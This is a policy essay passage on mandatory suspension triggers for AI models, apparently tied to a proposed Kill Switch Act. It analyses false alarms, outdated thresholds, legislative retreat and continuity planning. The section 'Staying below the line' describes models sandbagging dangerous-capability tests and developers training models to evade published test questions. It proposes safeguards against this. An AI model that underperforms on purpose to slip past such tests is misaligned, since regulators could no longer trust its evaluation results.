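A mandatory rule would sometimes require officials to suspend a safe model. Suppose that a regulator tests 1,000 versions of AI models and that 2% of them, or 20, would cause a disaster if they stayed online. The test detects 90% of the dangerous versions, which is 18. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 safe ones, which is 49. The chance that an alarm is real is then

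(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27.

So 67 versions fail the test, and about 27% of those are dangerous. That is well above society's 5% threshold for suspension but below the official's 30% threshold. She would suspend none of them if the decision were hers, but a rule requiring suspension after a failed test would make her suspend all 67.

In the earlier figures, a suspension does society 5 units of damage and a disaster does 100. If the official ignores the alarms, all 20 disasters happen and do 2,000 units of damage. Under the rule, the suspensions do 335 units and the two dangerous versions that passed the test do another 200, a total of 535. The rule is clearly better for society, even though almost three-quarters of the suspensions are mistakes.

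This result depends on how common dangerous versions are, which nobody knows. If only 0.2% of versions were dangerous, 3.5% of alarms would be real, and society would do better to ignore them. With this test, the rule is worthwhile if more than about 0.3% of versions are dangerous. A legislator who thinks dangerous versions are rarer than that should oppose the rule or demand a better test.

### Staying below the line

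A developer can avoid a trigger by making its model safer, or by improving the model's test scores without making it safer. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests with about 11 million diesel cars, whose software detected when a test was running and cut pollution until it ended. AI systems can do something similar. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that leading models, when told to, could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. A developer could also train a model to refuse every published test question, although it would still answer the same questions if they were reworded.

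Banks could also make themselves look healthier than they were by waiting to admit that loans had gone bad. The Offices of Inspector General reviewed 190 failed banks that had valued their assets at $175 billion. The FDIC marked those assets down by $64.7 billion. Some of that gap reflects the low prices of a hurried sale during a crisis, so it overstates how much the banks had hidden, but their accounts were clearly a poor guide to their health.

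Suppose such methods halve the test's detection rate, from 90% to 45%. Eleven dangerous versions now pass instead of two, and society's loss under the rule rises from 535 to 1,390, which is still better than 2,000. But the chance that a passing version is dangerous rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, and an official who sees a pass will feel safe in doing nothing. A regulator can make gaming harder by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and testing the version the public uses. It could also treat a concealed result as a failure, which would give the developer's engineers a reason to object to hiding it.

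A developer can also time a release to get ahead of a test. When China introduced automatic trading halts in January 2016, some investors appear to have sold faster as the market neared the level that would trigger a halt, because they feared being unable to sell later. A developer that expects its model to fail a test in March has a similar reason to release it in February and gain many users first. Testing models before release would prevent this.

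### Thresholds that go out of date

The first American rule for halting trading, introduced in 1988, applied when the Dow Jones index fell 250 points, then about 12%. The exchanges later raised the limit to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster. On 27 October 1997 the rule stopped trading after a fall of only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year. Regulators set the bank thresholds in 1992 and still had not changed them by 2011.

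AI thresholds will probably become outdated faster. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. If better methods and cheaper chips halve the cost of building an equally capable system every year, one that costs $400 million today would cost $100 million in two years, and the Act would no longer cover it. The annual update of definitions is meant to prevent this, but each update also gives developers' lobbyists a chance to weaken the rule.

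Lieu has said that specific requirements in a statute may need revisiting as technology changes. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out. Broad standards stay usable for longer, but they return the decision to officials. As a compromise, the statute could fix what happens when a model fails a test, while a technical body revises the test on a set schedule and never while a model's result is in dispute. Limits are also easier to agree on before any company has a product that exceeds them. The European code, according to Zhang and colleagues, calls for developers to define at least one tier of risk that no current model has reached.

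### Costly false alarms

A rule that suspends 49 safe versions for every 18 dangerous ones may not last, because each mistaken suspension angers users. Regulators could test each flagged version a second time. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms on average 16.2 of the 18 dangerous versions but only about 2.5 of the 49 safe ones. A version that fails both tests has an 87% chance of being dangerous, and even the department head would act on that without a rule.

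The second test also clears 1.8 dangerous versions that the first had caught. Suppose a mild restriction, with a loss of 1 unit, keeps each flagged version harmless until the second result arrives. Society's total loss is then about 540, almost the same as the 535 with a single test. But there are far fewer mistaken suspensions, so legislators are more likely to keep the rule. If the two tests share a blind spot, as tests written by the same people may, the regulator learns much less from a second failure.

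Zhang and colleagues describe a voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI that already sets out milder early triggers. It has "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A developer that reaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before it continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on development or release. GAO similarly wanted additional triggers for banks that required forceful action earlier. Bank regulators had tried in the 1990s to include a measure of how concentrated a bank's lending was, but could not find one that was reliable enough.

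### Legislatures that suspend the rule

The people who write a trigger can also remove it. In 1985 Congress passed a law that required the federal deficit to shrink every year and imposed automatic spending cuts if it did not. When the targets became painful, Congress postponed them in 1987 and replaced them in 1990. China's regulators acted faster on their rule for automatic trading halts. The rule closed the market twice in the first four trading days of 2016, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and they suspended it that night.

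A legislature may also weaken a rule when the danger seems remote. In 2018, Congress relaxed oversight of medium-sized banks. According to Reg Report, the main finding of the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank included that law among the causes of the bank's failure.

Large companies are the most likely to get an exception. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that big banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. An AI trigger would probably take effect without much protest if it applied to a small developer, but the legislature might meet within days to change the law if it applied to a company whose model ran government offices and hospitals.

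A legislature cannot permanently bind its successors, but it can make exceptions harder to grant quietly. The base-closure law did this by requiring a vote on the whole list. An AI law could likewise forbid exemptions for a single model and require a recorded vote to suspend the rule for everyone. The base-closure law's protection had limits. In 1995, the year before he faced re-election, Bill Clinton accepted the commission's list but tried to keep jobs at two large bases, in California and Texas, by moving the work to private contractors. Many members of Congress concluded that he had interfered with the process, and the next round of closures came ten years later.

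### Making it less painful to act

Even if a legislature can't force officials to act, it can make action less damaging. In the earlier example, 4 of the official's 6 units of political damage came from people who would lose the tool. If those people had a usable substitute and the damage from them fell to half a unit, her threshold would drop from 30% to 12.5%. She would then suspend the model on her staff's estimate of 15%, even without a trigger. Society's loss from the suspension would also fall.

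Older versions are the simplest substitute. Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary must consider requiring developers to be able to move customers to "a backup system or an earlier version". Developers will want to retire earlier versions because they need servers and maintenance. An earlier version may also have the same fault as its successor, as Anthropic found with Fable 5, so a regulator would have to test the backup before relying on it.

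Hospitals and power companies need a plan that works without any AI model. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and hospitals postponed operations, though those with good paper procedures could continue more of their work. A continuity plan for AI would name the tasks that can't stop, the staff who can do them by hand and the supplier that would take over the rest. The organisation would have to rehearse the plan, for example by working without the model for one day every six months. Rehearsals are expensive and unpopular, but without them the plan is likely to fail once the staff who remember the old methods have left. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the prospect of shutdown orders already raises continuity concerns for businesses.

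A partial order can leave most users unaffected. The bill's list of graduated measures includes slowing a model down and disabling one capability, and developers would also need the means to suspend particular accounts. These means have to be ready beforehand. The June order cut off everyone because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. If a developer had already verified its hospital customers, it could keep them online while it suspended anonymous accounts. Verifying every user would make orders even more precise, but users would lose considerable privacy.

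Partial orders also tempt officials to do too little. Suppose that disabling one capability removes 80% of the risk but causes a loss of half a unit for society and 1 unit of political damage for the official. At a 15% risk, society's expected loss is 3.5 with the partial order and 5 with a full suspension, so the partial order is better. At a 40% risk, society's expected loss from the partial order rises to 8.5, and a suspension would be better. But the official's own expected loss is 2.6 from the partial order and 6 from the suspension, so she still chooses the partial order.

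An expiry date makes an order easier to issue, because users and investors know that it won't continue indefinitely through neglect. A law could end every suspension after 30 days unless the official renewed it with written reasons. This would also make it harder to keep punishing a disliked company after the danger had passed. The Kill Switch Act contains no such limit, so an order without an end date would stay in force until the secretary withdrew it or a court struck it down.

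But an expiry date makes release the default. An official who is afraid to renew the order can let it lapse without announcing anything, so the developer only has to make renewal look politically damaging. If the department head issued a 30-day order five weeks before the election, it would expire five days before the vote. Congress could require her to give reasons for letting an order lapse as well as for renewing it, and to publish the test result that persuaded her. If a suspension began with a failed test, Congress could keep it in force until the model passed.

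Renewal can also become a formality. American presidents must renew a declared national emergency every year or it ends, and they have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Requiring written reasons is a check only if someone reads them and can reject them. A legislature could require its own vote after a second or third renewal, when officials should have had several months to show what they had found.
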